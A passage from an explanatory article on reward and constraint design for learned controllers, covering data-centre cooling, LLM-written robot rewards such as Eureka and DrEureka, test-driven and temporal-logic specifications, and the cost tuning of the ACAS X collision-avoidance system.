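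Trane's controller had just been retuned, so the savings might be larger at a neglected plant. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the machines run close to capacity and the controller has few choices. The trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so including a full summer could lower the average savings.

### A model that ignored its own actions

Most of the problems Luo and colleagues list come from modelling and running real plants, rather than from the reward formula. They had no accurate simulator, and one plant produces only about 300 records a day. Equipment gets dirty and sensors drift. In cold weather, some plants can cool water without running the chillers' compressors, which changes the settings and limits that apply. Actions also work on different timescales. A change in water flow takes effect in about five minutes, but a chiller could not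 switch on or off more than once every two hours, far beyond the controller's 15-minute forecast. The researchers therefore used handwritten rules to decide how many chillers to run.

The old controller followed fixed rules, so many settings hardly varied in its records. The networks trained on those records learned to predict energy use from the weather and load alone. Their predictions scored well but were useless for choosing between settings, because the predicted energy use was the same for every setting.

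The engineers caught this with a few dozen tests based on known relationships. For example, when the load is 200 tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW), two chillers use more power than one, but at 800 tons they use less. Each test changed one setting in a recorded situation and checked whether the predicted energy use moved as expected. The engineers came to rely mainly on the average score on these tests when deciding whether to deploy a new model, even when its ordinary prediction error had increased. Training only on data from days when the learned controller ran the plant also helped, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much data.

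The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers rarely connect a forecast's accuracy to the energy it saves. The chiller models show how widely the two can diverge.

### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

Some newer systems give reinforcement learning direct control. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on a commercial data centre's past records and let it set the fan speeds and water valves of the units that blow cold air into the server rooms. They report energy savings of 14% to 21% across 2,000 hours of experiments, without breaking any limits.

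Phaidra (2026), a company that sells cooling control, announced in March that its reinforcement learning agent had managed liquid cooling for AI computers at NVIDIA and CoreWeave. The agent uses the computers' power draw as an early warning of heat and sends target values to the units that circulate the coolant. By Phaidra's own figures, it cut temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned conventional control, but the announcement gives no measured energy saving. Phaidra and CoreWeave were extending the agent across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet. Phaidra's earlier article, *Orchestrating AI factory cooling at gigawatt scale* (2026), describes agents that kept learning after they went live on a 100-megawatt cluster. Tests run before launch become less relevant as a policy changes.

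Other announcements of "AI" cooling may not involve reinforcement learning. Aligned Data Centers adopted a Phaidra product in September 2026 that gives insights to human operators. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a system that predicts the thermal state of servers and adjusts the cooling. That system could use reinforcement learning or ordinary predictive control.

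Sources disagree on whether Google's well-known data centre cooling system uses reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source, whereas Luo and colleagues, some of them from Google, describe their own algorithm as similar to the one used there. The label may matter less than it seems, because their chiller controller also predicts 15 minutes ahead and searches for the best settings, much as predictive control does.

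### Penalties and constraints

A designer can put a limit into the reward as a penalty or state it separately as a constraint. Suppose policy A uses 100 units of energy and always keeps the limit, while policy B uses 80 units and breaks it in 5% of hours. With a penalty of $k$ units per percentage point of hours in violation, energy plus penalty comes to 100 for A and $80 + 5k$ for B. If $k$ is below 4, B gets the higher reward even though it breaks the limit.

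Now suppose energy counts double, perhaps because the price of electricity has doubled. The costs become 200 and $160 + 5k$, and the threshold rises to 8. A penalty of 5 used to protect the limit, but now the controller does better by breaking it, even though nobody has decided that overheating matters less.

A constraint removes this dependence on the price. If $E(\pi)$ is the energy that policy $\pi$ uses, $B(\pi)$ the percentage of hours in which it breaks the limit, and $d$ the percentage allowed, the problem is

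$$\min_\pi\; E(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad B(\pi) \le d$$

With $d = 0$, the frugal policy is ruled out at any price. Many learning algorithms can't handle a constraint directly, so designers often convert it into its Lagrangian form:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \min_\pi\; \Big[E(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(B(\pi) - d\big)\Big]$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, this is a penalty of $\lambda$ per percentage point. But the algorithm sets $\lambda$ itself, raising it while the policy breaks the limit too often and lowering it, though never below zero, when the policy breaks the limit less often than allowed. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0 and each round adds half of $B(\pi) - d$. The frugal policy scores better in the first two rounds, which raises $\lambda$ to 2.5 and then to 5. The cautious policy then scores better, and $\lambda$ stays at 5. If the weight on energy then doubles, the frugal policy scores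 better for two more rounds, $\lambda$ reaches 10, and the cautious policy scores better again.

The algorithm found the right penalty only by running the frugal policy and observing that it broke the limit, which is fine in a simulator but not in a hospital's cooling plant. A plant can also meet a limit on average while breaking it for long periods. If $d$ is 1%, the algorithm keeps switching between the two policies and uses the frugal one about a fifth of the time, so it meets the limit on average but not during the frugal stretches. Over a year, a 5% limit allows 438 hours of overheating, so a plant could satisfy it while overheating for 18 days in a row during a heatwave.

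Operators therefore usually want limits that hold at every moment. Luo and colleagues state their problem this way:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le a_t \le y \;\text{ and }\; c(s_t, \dots, s_{T_c}) \le u$$

The bounds $x$ and $y$ apply to the settings $a_t$. The function $c$ summarises a sensor's readings up to the time $T_c$, for example by taking the highest, and $u$ is the limit on that summary. The managers could tolerate small violations, but the researchers found it very hard to get specific penalty values from them, so they filtered out combinations of settings that looked likely to break a limit. The filter keeps the readings within limits only if its predictions are right.

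Penalties can still work. The reward that Zhan and colleagues used subtracts the cube of each fan's speed, and for each temperature sensor in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers it subtracts a multiple of

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\,T - \rho}\right)$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $\rho$ is the limit. This is 0.007 at five degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 5.007 at five degrees above it. The penalty begins before the limit, which encourages the policy to leave a margin.

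The reward can still favour saving energy over keeping to the temperature limit. If slowing one fan from full speed to 80% pushes one sensor from a degree below the limit to a degree above, the fan penalty falls by 0.488 times the fan weight and the temperature penalty rises by the temperature weight. Leaving aside the reward's other terms, breaking the limit raises the reward if the temperature weight is less than about half the fan weight. The reported absence of violations suggests that the weights suited that data centre, but a different one might need others. On a small test bed of 22 servers, Zhan and colleagues found that two rival learning methods used less energy but did poorly on thermal safety.

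### What a constraint leaves open

People still have to choose the right limits. In the chiller trials, some limits conflicted, so at times no settings satisfied them all and control returned to the old system. Other limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and some prevented the learned controller from doing things the old one did routinely. The researchers and Trane relaxed these limits together. Relaxing a limit tends to increase the savings, so it would be sensible for someone with no stake in the savings to approve each change.

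Enforcing a constraint also depends on an accurate sensor. At one point, the water supplied to the building could be no warmer than 45°F. One chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the supply pipe, and the controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F while the supply sensor read 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement because the controller had corrected for a badly calibrated sensor. That is true if the supply sensor was accurate. If the chiller's sensor was the accurate one, the building received water 2°F too warm and the records showed no violation. The controller receives the same readings in both cases, so only a third thermometer could show which sensor was accurate.

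Sensor errors also matter more once a controller is saving energy. A plant that runs at 42°F can have a 2°F sensor error and still be below a 45°F limit, but an efficient controller runs closer to the limit and loses that margin.

Finally, constraints protect only the quantities that someone has listed. The chiller operators limited how often the machines could switch on and off. Without that limit, a controller rewarded only for saving energy could have switched them every few minutes, and the wear would have led to repair bills much later. Leaving a quantity out treats it as unimportant, as with the outcomes missing from driving rewards. Facility managers can easily judge whether a particular situation is acceptable, but they had never needed to write down every limit in advance.

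### Finding a mismatch in a running plant

The tokamak policies had no running measure of their performance, but a cooling plant's power meters record continuously, so operators can calculate the reward every day. A good reward shows only that the measured quantity has improved. To check whether the plant is doing what people want, operators need measures that the controller does not optimise.

The chiller researchers inferred that occupants were as comfortable as before because the controller respected the managers' limits. Room temperatures and complaints would have shown whether those limits were enough. Efficiency ratios can also mislead. Zhan and colleagues compare controllers partly by the energy the air-cooling units use divided by the energy the servers use. Servers often have built-in fans that speed up in warmer air. If a controller let the room get warmer, the fans would use more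 electricity, which would make the ratio look better. Measuring total electricity use for the same computing work would reveal the problem.

A comparison between periods has to separate the controller's effect from everything else that changes. One of the data centre studies compared two days of conventional control in mid-May with two days of learned control at the end of June, and another used two 14-day runs. The researchers chose periods with similar server loads, but other conditions, such as the temperature of the water arriving from the chillers, could still differ.

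Alternating days between controllers is a stronger design, but one controller can shift energy use onto the next. If it lets the building warm up shortly before its day ends, the next controller has to use extra energy to cool the building down. Analysts who discard the first two hours after each handover leave that energy out of the comparison. They can check for this by comparing the controllers' energy use in the discarded hours.

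Operator overrides provide information that the reward function can't. In the chiller trials, a person had to flip a switch before the learned controller could take over. The old controller returned automatically if a limit was broken by more than a set tolerance or if no valid settings remained, and either company could also intervene by hand. Some of these interruptions led the engineers to faulty data, so each override should have a recorded reason. Analysts also have to count the hours after an override, because otherwise a controller that drops out on the hottest afternoons will seem better than it is. A lack of overrides is weaker evidence, since it may only mean that nobody was watching.

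Sensors need their own checks. When only one chiller is running, its outlet sensor and the sensor on the shared pipe should give nearly the same reading. Luo and colleagues plotted one against the other and found drift, followed by a sudden jump when someone recalibrated the chiller sensors. They also found stuck sensors, impossible values and readings in different units from the limits. The list of faults from the first site made checking the second much quicker. Power meters need the same checks because the reward is calculated from their readings. If a pump's meter failed and read zero, a controller that retrains every day would soon learn to treat the pump as using no power.

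### Reward Reports

Once operators find a mismatch, they may change the reward, a limit or a sensor, and a few years later everyone may have forgotten why. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) propose a living document that records what a system optimises and how that changes. It has six parts: basic details of the system, the intent behind the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the evaluation, and maintenance. The maintenance part states how often to revisit the report and which events should trigger an earlier review. It also contains a changelog, which the researchers consider the main difference from other machine learning documentation.

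Their traffic example imagines that the California Department of Transportation (Caltrans) uses a learned controller to smooth traffic at an exit from State Route 24 near Oakland. The controller recommends lanes and acceleration to automated cars. Its reward is

$$r(t) = 25 - |25 - v(t)| - 0.1 \sum_i \max\left[1 - h_i(t),\, 0\right]$$

where $v(t)$ is the overall speed of traffic in metres per second and $h_i(t)$ is the gap in seconds between automated car $i$ and the car in front. The constant 25 rewards the controller for every step without a collision, because a collision ends the simulation. Following at half a second instead of one second costs 0.05, so one car's tailgating pays if it brings overall speed more than 0.05 m/s closer to the target. With the formula written out, a city official can question that exchange rate.

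The report also lists oversight metrics, which people monitor but the controller does not optimise. One is the longest time any vehicle spends in the controlled area. This metric would have exposed the controller that raised average speed by stranding a car on the ramp.

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Tests in simulation | First report |
| January 2021 | Trial on the road begins | Reviews and retraining every six weeks |
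| February 2021 | Performance falls short of the simulation | Simulated stretch of road extended from 500 to 800 metres |
| April 2021 | Controller slows traffic around diesel vehicles | New metrics for diesel traffic, but no change to the reward |
| May 2021 | Fewer diesel vehicles use the exit | None |
| June 2021 | Residents complain about diesel vehicles on their streets | Emergency meeting and a task force |

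In May, the new metrics showed less congestion from diesel vehicles at the exit, but the vehicles had moved to residential streets outside the area the metrics covered. The complaints revealed this about ten weeks after officials first recorded the unusual behaviour. The changelog could not prevent the problem, but it let officials trace the complaints back to the controller.

All of this is fictional. Gilbert and colleagues also prepared reports for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero and the film recommendation site MovieLens, and set up a public collection that others can add to. They worked with BlenderBot's designers on the first report and based the MovieLens report on a published history of the site. These examples are not evidence that operators have adopted such reports. A stronger test would be for an operator to keep one on its own plant for several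 years, including the entries that show its mistakes.

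## Robot rewards written by language models or replaced by tests

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were not as good as they could be. Robotics researchers have since tried two ways to avoid this work. One is to let a language model do the trial and error, writing the reward as code. The other is to specify tests that a good run must pass and let a program work out a reward from them.

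### How Eureka works

Eureka repeats a cycle of five steps:

1. The language model GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines the robot's state and actions. It writes 16 reward functions.
2. A learner trains a policy in simulation on each reward function that runs without errors.
3. A separate success measure scores each policy.
4. The program summarises in text how the success score and each term of the best reward function changed during training.
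5. GPT-4 reads that reward function and the summary, and writes 16 revised versions.

Each search runs the cycle five times, and each task gets five separate searches, for a total of 400 reward functions. The term-by-term summary matters because a success score alone doesn't show what to change. If a term hardly moved during training, for instance, the learner could not optimise it as written, and the instructions suggest rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. When the researchers kept only the success score, average performance on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

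The Eureka paper compares its generated rewards with those that the benchmarks' designers wrote for 29 simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to handling objects with two robot hands. The abstract reports that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because it equals 24 of the 29 tasks, and the paper's text reports that Eureka matched or exceeded the experts on 24. The comparison favoured Eureka because its search chose among hundreds of candidate rewards using the same success measure that decided the result, but the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards.

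Eureka also improved rewards that people had written, even poor ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are generally good at identifying which quantities matter but worse at combining them into a reward.

### Someone still has to define success

In the terms used for earlier experiments, Eureka's success measures are the true rewards, and GPT-4 searches for proxies that are easier to learn from. Many of these measures only record whether the robot succeeded, so they would give an untrained controller almost no guidance. They still determine which of the 400 reward functions is chosen, and any fault in them carries over to the result.

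One task is to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The success measure checks only that the kettle's spout is close to the bucket, so a policy could succeed without pouring anything. In another task, DoorOpenInward, the success measure requires the door handles to be far apart, as they would be with the doors open. But the task description given to GPT-4, copied from the benchmark, is to close an open door. A reward function that followed this description would train the wrong behaviour, and the success measure would be the only part of the loop that could reveal it.

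A correct measure can still leave out something people want. In one experiment, a simulated humanoid was told to run as fast as possible, and the measure was distance covered. A person then watched it run and described what to correct, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The policy trained on the revised reward ran a little slower, but a large majority of the 20 people who saw videos of both policies preferred it. Its gait looked safer and more stable, qualities that distance covered does not measure.

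### From simulation to a walking robot

Eureka's experiments were all in simulation. A year later, in *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) tried to apply the method to a real Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints. The task was to walk at 2 metres per second along a 5-metre track. A policy trained on an ordinary Eureka reward did not walk at all on the real robot. In simulation, a policy can often score higher by overexerting the motors or moving unnaturally, so the search tends to favour rewards without safety terms.

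DrEureka adds safety instructions to the task description. For the walking task, they ask for steady, smooth movement, a level torso about 0.34 metres above the ground, and joints that stay within their limits. The final reward function multiplies five scores:

$$r = e^{-|v-2|} \times e^{-5|z-0.34|} \times e^{-5\,\theta} \times L \times e^{-0.1\,\Delta}$$

Here $v$ is the forward speed, $z$ is the torso's height, $\theta$ measures how far the torso tilts, and $\Delta$ is the change in the commands since the last step. $L$ is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise.

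Because the scores are multiplied, a good score on one aim cannot make up for a zero on another. A robot that runs perfectly but has one joint past its limit gets no reward at that step, while one that stands still in the right posture gets $e^{-2}$, or 0.135. Every term in the formula corresponds to something in the written instructions, so people had decided what to measure before GPT-4 chose the mathematical form and the scales.

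The safety instructions did not change how the search chose the winning reward function. For walking, the success measure depends only on how close the robot's speed is to the target, so a reward function that ignored them would still win if its policy stayed closer to the target speed. A designer could rely less on the language model's compliance by adding joint limits and motor effort to the success measure.

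The second addition deals with differences between the simulator and the real world. Engineers often vary friction, weight and other physical properties during training so that the policy does not depend on exact values. DrEureka tests a trained policy while changing one property at a time, and records the range over which the policy still works. GPT-4 then picks a narrower range within those limits. In one example, the policy worked with friction between 0 and 10, and GPT-4 chose between 0.5 and 5. The researchers trained policies on 16 such sets of ranges and tested them all on the robot.

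| Reward and training | Speed on the real robot (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed reward and ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka, no safety instructions, fixed physics | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka reward, fixed physics | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 sets of ranges | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

The second and third rows suggest that the safety instructions enabled the robot to walk, since neither policy had trained with varied physics. The average of the 16 is a fairer comparison with the human design than the best one is, because the researchers had to test all 16 on the robot to find the best. Even the average slightly favors DrEureka, since its policies only had to walk at one speed, while the human-designed policy had learned to walk at a range of speeds.

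In a second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube as far as possible. DrEureka's policies turned it 4.67 radians on average, compared with 3.24 for the human-designed policy. However, they held the cube for only 16.3 seconds on average, while the human-designed policy never dropped it. DrEureka also trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no existing reward to copy. Tethered to a person for support, the robot stayed on for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory and, with its speed limited, for over four minutes in outdoor trials.

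Testing every candidate on the machine is practical when the robot costs less than $10,000 and a failed test means a fall on a short track, but it can still be hazardous. When GPT-4 chose the ranges without first learning which values the policy could handle, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the robot's motor protection. An operator could not test 16 unproven policies this way on a cooling plant or a tokamak.

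### Weights from imagined outcomes

Eureka and DrEureka used GPT-4, which newer language models have far surpassed. A newer model may write better code, but it still needs information about how people would trade one aim against another. In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 and EARS (Experience-free Autonomous Reward Specification), a method that learned the highway rewards described earlier from preferences between hypothetical outcomes. EARS never runs the environment, so it has no equivalent of Eureka's success measure.

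In its first stage, one copy of the language model plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. They list possible objectives, drop any that cannot be measured from the available observations, and write the rest as short pieces of code. They also estimate the lowest and highest total each term could reach over a run.

The second stage finds the weights. The program generates outcomes by picking a random total for each term within its estimated range, and a judge chooses between two outcomes that differ in at most two terms. Suppose one outcome for a diabetes patient has 5,000 readings in the healthy range and uses 900 units of insulin, while another has 4,000 healthy readings and uses 500 units. If the judge prefers the first, 1,000 extra healthy readings must matter more than 400 extra units of insulin, so each healthy reading must matter more than 0.4 units.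 The program then looks for the pair whose ranking varies most across the weights that are still possible, and the judge chooses again. In the tests with written descriptions, the judge was also Gemini 3, which answered each question three times, and the majority answer was used.

One glucose objective combined low health risk with economical use of insulin, and treated death as a catastrophe. The table gives the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between each reward function and the true reward, averaged over three repetitions:

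| Description of the objective | Model writes the whole reward | Weights learned from the model's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | not tested |
| Realistic, as a careful person might write it | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Very detailed, based on the true reward's code | 0.21 | 0.84 |

If there are no ties, a score of 0.27 means the reward function put 63.5% of pairs in the right order, and 0.85 means 92.5%. When the model wrote the reward directly, even a very detailed description barely helped. The 0.27 has a standard error of 0.29, so the three repetitions must have differed widely. The gap between 0.27 and 0.85 is slightly less than two standard errors. The comparison with the very detailed description is more reliable, because the standard error is 0.17 for the score of 0.21 and almost zero for the score of 0.84.

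EARS had a smaller advantage over direct writing on a second glucose objective, based on the cost of treatment. With a realistic description, EARS scored 0.89 and direct writing 0.79. EARS did worse than direct writing on the highway objective mentioned earlier, which rewarded keeping safe distances, driving near a target speed and accelerating gently. With the realistic description, EARS scored close to zero and direct writing 0.27.

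The true reward for that traffic objective is questionable because a collision scores zero, while a step without one can score less. If traffic is almost stationary and one automated car follows half a second behind the car ahead, the speed term is close to zero and the gap penalty is 0.05, so the step scores about −0.05, less than a crash would. The realistic description states that a collision should earn zero, but also that safety is the absolute baseline. A reward function that treated a crash as the worst outcome would follow the safety requirement but lose alignment with the true reward.

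No people judged the outcomes. Asking a language model three times gives less protection against error than asking three people, because the same misunderstanding can recur in every answer.

The researchers also did not train any policies on the learned rewards, because training in these environments is expensive. They scored the reward functions on runs from policies at various stages of training on the true reward. Because those policies were not optimised for the learned reward, the runs may contain few examples of behaviour that exploits its flaws. The designer would still have to train a policy on the learned reward and look at what it does.

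### Tests in place of a handwritten reward

Yu, Wu and Ke (2025), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, ask the designer for tests on whole trajectories instead of a reward for each step. A pass-or-fail test states what counts as success. A guiding test gives a number that shows how close a run came. For a simulated two-legged robot that has to run, they used three of each:

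| Aim | Pass-or-fail test | Guiding test |
|---|---|---|
| Stay upright | cosine of the torso's angle is at least 0.9 at every step | number of steps on which it is |
| Stand tall | torso height is at least 1.2 at every step | number of steps on which it is |
| Run fast | average speed is at least 8 | average speed |

The learner still needs a reward at each step, so the program constructs one by comparing pairs of runs. If both runs pass every test, they tie. Otherwise, the run that passes more tests wins. If they pass the same number, the program compares them on individual tests, starting with the one that runs have passed least often, and then on the guiding tests, starting with the one that seems to have improved least. A neural network learns a return from these comparisons, much as other methods learn one from people's preferences. A second network splits the return into rewards for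 single steps, and an ordinary learning algorithm trains on those.

Yu and colleagues compared two versions of the method, which differ in how they keep the learned return stable, with training on the benchmark's handwritten reward:

| Average result | Required | Handwritten reward | Tests, first version | Tests, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of torso angle | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
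| Torso height | 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Speed | 8 | 6.80 | 6.78 | 6.45 |

The policy trained on the handwritten reward ran with its torso too low, even though that reward gave height more weight than uprightness. The first test-driven version averaged the required height at almost the same speed. But none of the policies reached the required speed, so none met all three requirements. The averages also don't show whether the robot's torso stayed high enough at every step, as the test requires.

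An advantage of this approach is that a run that passes every test gains nothing in the comparison by exceeding the requirements. When Yu and colleagues lowered the required speed to 2, 4 and 6 and kept the posture requirement the same, the robot averaged 2.05, 4.01 and 5.86. A controller that settles near the required speed has less incentive for extreme behaviour than one whose reward always increases with speed. This protection is incomplete because the learner maximises the networks' output, which may keep rising beyond the threshold.

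New requirements are also easy to add. When a fourth test required the torso to reach a height of at least 1.5 during the run, the robot learned to jump as it ran. With a weighted sum, a designer would have had to decide how to weight jumping against speed.

Designers still face trade-offs after removing the weights, though. Suppose a car is tested on avoiding collisions, arriving on time and giving a smooth ride. The program ranks a punctual, smooth trip that hits a pedestrian above a safe trip that is late and jerky, because the first passes two tests and the second passes only one. Yu and colleagues note that designers can change the order of comparison, and here they would need to put the collision test first.

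A designer can choose a threshold as badly as a weight. In the earlier highway example, the average speed was 20 m/s with merging and 23.8 with the ramp blocked, so a test requiring at least 22 would reject merging and accept blocking the ramp. The designer could add a test that no journey takes more than five minutes, but only after thinking of a car that never leaves the ramp. Even a simple error in a number can change the result. In one appendix to the paper, the required speed is 10 for a simulated cheetah and 5 for a four-legged robot, but another appendix swaps these numbers. The cheetah's best average was 9.88, which fails a threshold of 10 but easily passes a threshold of 5.

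The experiments used only simulated robots, and the tests used quantities that the benchmark's designers had already chosen for their reward. The results show that tests can replace the formula that combines those quantities, but not that tests make it easier to find the right quantities. The paper also proves that learning moves a policy closer to passing every test if runs nearer to success always have higher returns. The program cannot measure how near a run is to success, so the order of comparison is a rule of thumb that the proof does not cover.

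### A rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on behavior over time. Its basic operators include "always", written $\mathbf{G}$, and "eventually", written $\mathbf{F}$. Signal temporal logic, a version for measured quantities, adds time limits and computes the margin by which a run satisfies a rule. This margin serves as a guiding test, so the designer does not have to write one separately.

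Take the sentence "Whenever the torso drops below 1.2, it must be back at 1.2 or above within half a second." If $h$ is the torso's height, the formula is

$$\mathbf{G}\left(h < 1.2 \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,\,0.5]}\; h \ge 1.2\right)$$

To compute the margin, "always" becomes a minimum over time and "eventually" becomes a maximum. The formula then reduces to

$$\rho = \min_t \; \max_{t \le t' \le t + 0.5} \left(h_{t'} - 1.2\right)$$

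The program finds the greatest height in each half-second window, takes the lowest of these, and subtracts 1.2. The run satisfies the rule if the result is positive and breaks it if the result is negative.

Suppose a sensor measures the height every quarter of a second and reads 1.30, 1.25, 1.10, 1.15, 1.22 and 1.28. Each window covers three readings. The maximum heights in the four complete windows are 1.30, 1.25, 1.22 and 1.28. The lowest of these is 1.22, so the margin is 1.22 − 1.2 = 0.02 and the run passes. If the robot took a quarter of a second longer to recover, with a reading of 1.18 between 1.15 and 1.22, one window would have a maximum of 1.18. The margin would then be −0.02 and the run would fail.

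The most faithful reward is the margin itself, given once at the end of the run. Without discounting, the return then ranks runs exactly as the margin does, but the learner gets no feedback until the end. Adding up the margins of all the windows gives earlier feedback but can reverse the ranking. A run that breaks the rule in one of four windows, with margins of 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and −0.02, would total 0.88, while the passing run would total only 0.25.

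A safer choice is a reward of −1 at the end of each window that fails and 0 otherwise, because success elsewhere cannot then cancel a failure. For this reward to be a function of the state, the state has to include the time since the torso was last high enough. If the designer adds a separate reward for speed, a fast enough robot may earn enough from it to outweigh the −1, as with the temperature penalties in cooling plants.

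The logic can also combine rules. The margin for "stay tall and run fast" is the smaller of the two margins, so a large margin on one rule can't make up for a small margin on the other. But one margin is a height and the other is a speed, so the designer has to put them on a common scale, just as fusion researchers had to compare centimetres with amperes.

An engineer can use the same formula to check recordings from the real robot, and two engineers who read it will agree on which runs pass. But the rule itself may be wrong. If a robot's height repeats the pattern 1.10, 1.10, 1.21, every window contains one reading of 1.21, so the robot passes with a margin of 0.01 even though two-thirds of its readings are too low. The formula correctly translates the sentence, but the sentence doesn't limit how often the torso may drop.

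## Aircraft collision avoidance and testing over the full input range

Engineers can check a temporal logic rule on every recording they have, but a controller may later meet a situation that no recording contains. Designers of aircraft collision avoidance systems face an extreme version of this problem because airliners hardly ever collide. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate for jet transport aircraft at about one mid-air collision every 100 million flight hours.

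Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which uses handwritten rules to tell pilots when to climb or descend. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how those rules failed over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew followed an air traffic controller's instructions to descend instead, and the aircraft collided. Reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it. Engineers later changed the rules to cover that situation.

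ACAS X, the intended successor, replaces the rules with a table that a computer calculates from a cost function. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed it for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

### Costs in place of rules

ACAS X does not learn by trial and error. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a web page from a computing centre in Massachusetts, attributes the system to machine learning, but the engineers' own papers describe dynamic programming. This method calculates the lowest expected cost from every state of a model:

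$$J_k(s) = \min_a\left[C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,J_{k-1}(s')\right]$$

Here $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of advisory $a$ in state $s$, $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next, and $J_k(s)$ is the lowest expected cost over the next $k$ steps. The calculation starts with $J_0 = 0$ and adds one step at a time. In flight, the system estimates its current state once a second and picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

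Choosing the costs is as hard as choosing a reward for a learner. But when ACAS X gives a bad advisory, the fault must lie in the costs, the model or the approximations that make the calculation possible, because engineers can rule out insufficient training.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in a Lincoln Laboratory report, start with a simple head-on encounter. The state has five variables: the intruder's relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the time to closest approach, and the current advisory with any delay before the pilot responds. The grid has 21 × 21 × 21 × 41 × 23 points, or 8.7 million, and solving it on one processor core took under a minute.

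| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First alert | 0.01 |
| Stronger version of the same advisory | 0.009 |
| Reversal of direction | 0.01 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

The report describes its penalties as "chosen somewhat arbitrarily", but they still determine when an alert is worthwhile. The penalty for one near mid-air collision equals the penalty for 100 alerts, so an alert increases the expected total reward if it lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. If the advisory lasts 20 seconds, it also forgoes 0.002 in small rewards, which raises the threshold to 1.2 points. This threshold is the same kind of indifference point that revealed flaws in the driving rewards.

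The model matters as much as the costs. It assumes that a pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond to a first alert, so an alert can't help with five seconds or less left, and the optimal policy stays silent to avoid the 0.01 cost, even though a real pilot might respond in three seconds. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that departures from a fixed response model can degrade safety, and they optimise for a range of responses instead. When the model gives pilots some chance of responding sooner, the system also alerts later in an encounter.

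### Nine rounds of tuning

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the team retuned the costs nine times in 15 months. The team compared each version with TCAS on safety, disruption to normal traffic and acceptability to pilots. Their main safety measure was the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

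The team estimated the risk ratio from millions of simulated encounters, using a model based on nine months of US radar data. To assess disruption, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy areas around airports. They also examined hundreds of encounters individually and used a flight deck simulator to check the timing of alerts.

The first version of ACAS X issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it changed direction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and set an infinite penalty for any reversal after the first. An infinite penalty works as a constraint, so ACAS X can't reverse a second time even if the intruder unexpectedly changes course twice.

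The early versions issued fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the climb and descend commands that disrupt traffic most. The cost function had no term for how much a command would change the aircraft's path, so the team added one that grows with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. They also raised the general penalty for alerts.

By the ninth version, the risk ratio was 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. Reversals fell by about two-thirds and disruptive alerts by 28%. (The paper gives the fall in total alerts as both 50% and 59%.) The number of advisories that later had to be strengthened rose by 6%, although the team required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every measure. Holland and colleagues explain that the system starts with the mildest advisory that seems safe and strengthens it if necessary.

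This was trial and error, which Knox and colleagues criticised in driving research. The ACAS X team had the advantages of explicit measures and an existing system to beat. They also used no learning algorithm, so their costs could not overfit to the quirks of one. The costs could still overfit to the encounters used for tuning. A separate European encounter model gave some protection against this on safety, but the team used the same recorded US encounters to tune the alerts and to report how much they had improved.

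### Four meanings of "tested over the full range"

After so many simulated encounters, someone might describe a system as tested over its full range. That could mean any of four things:

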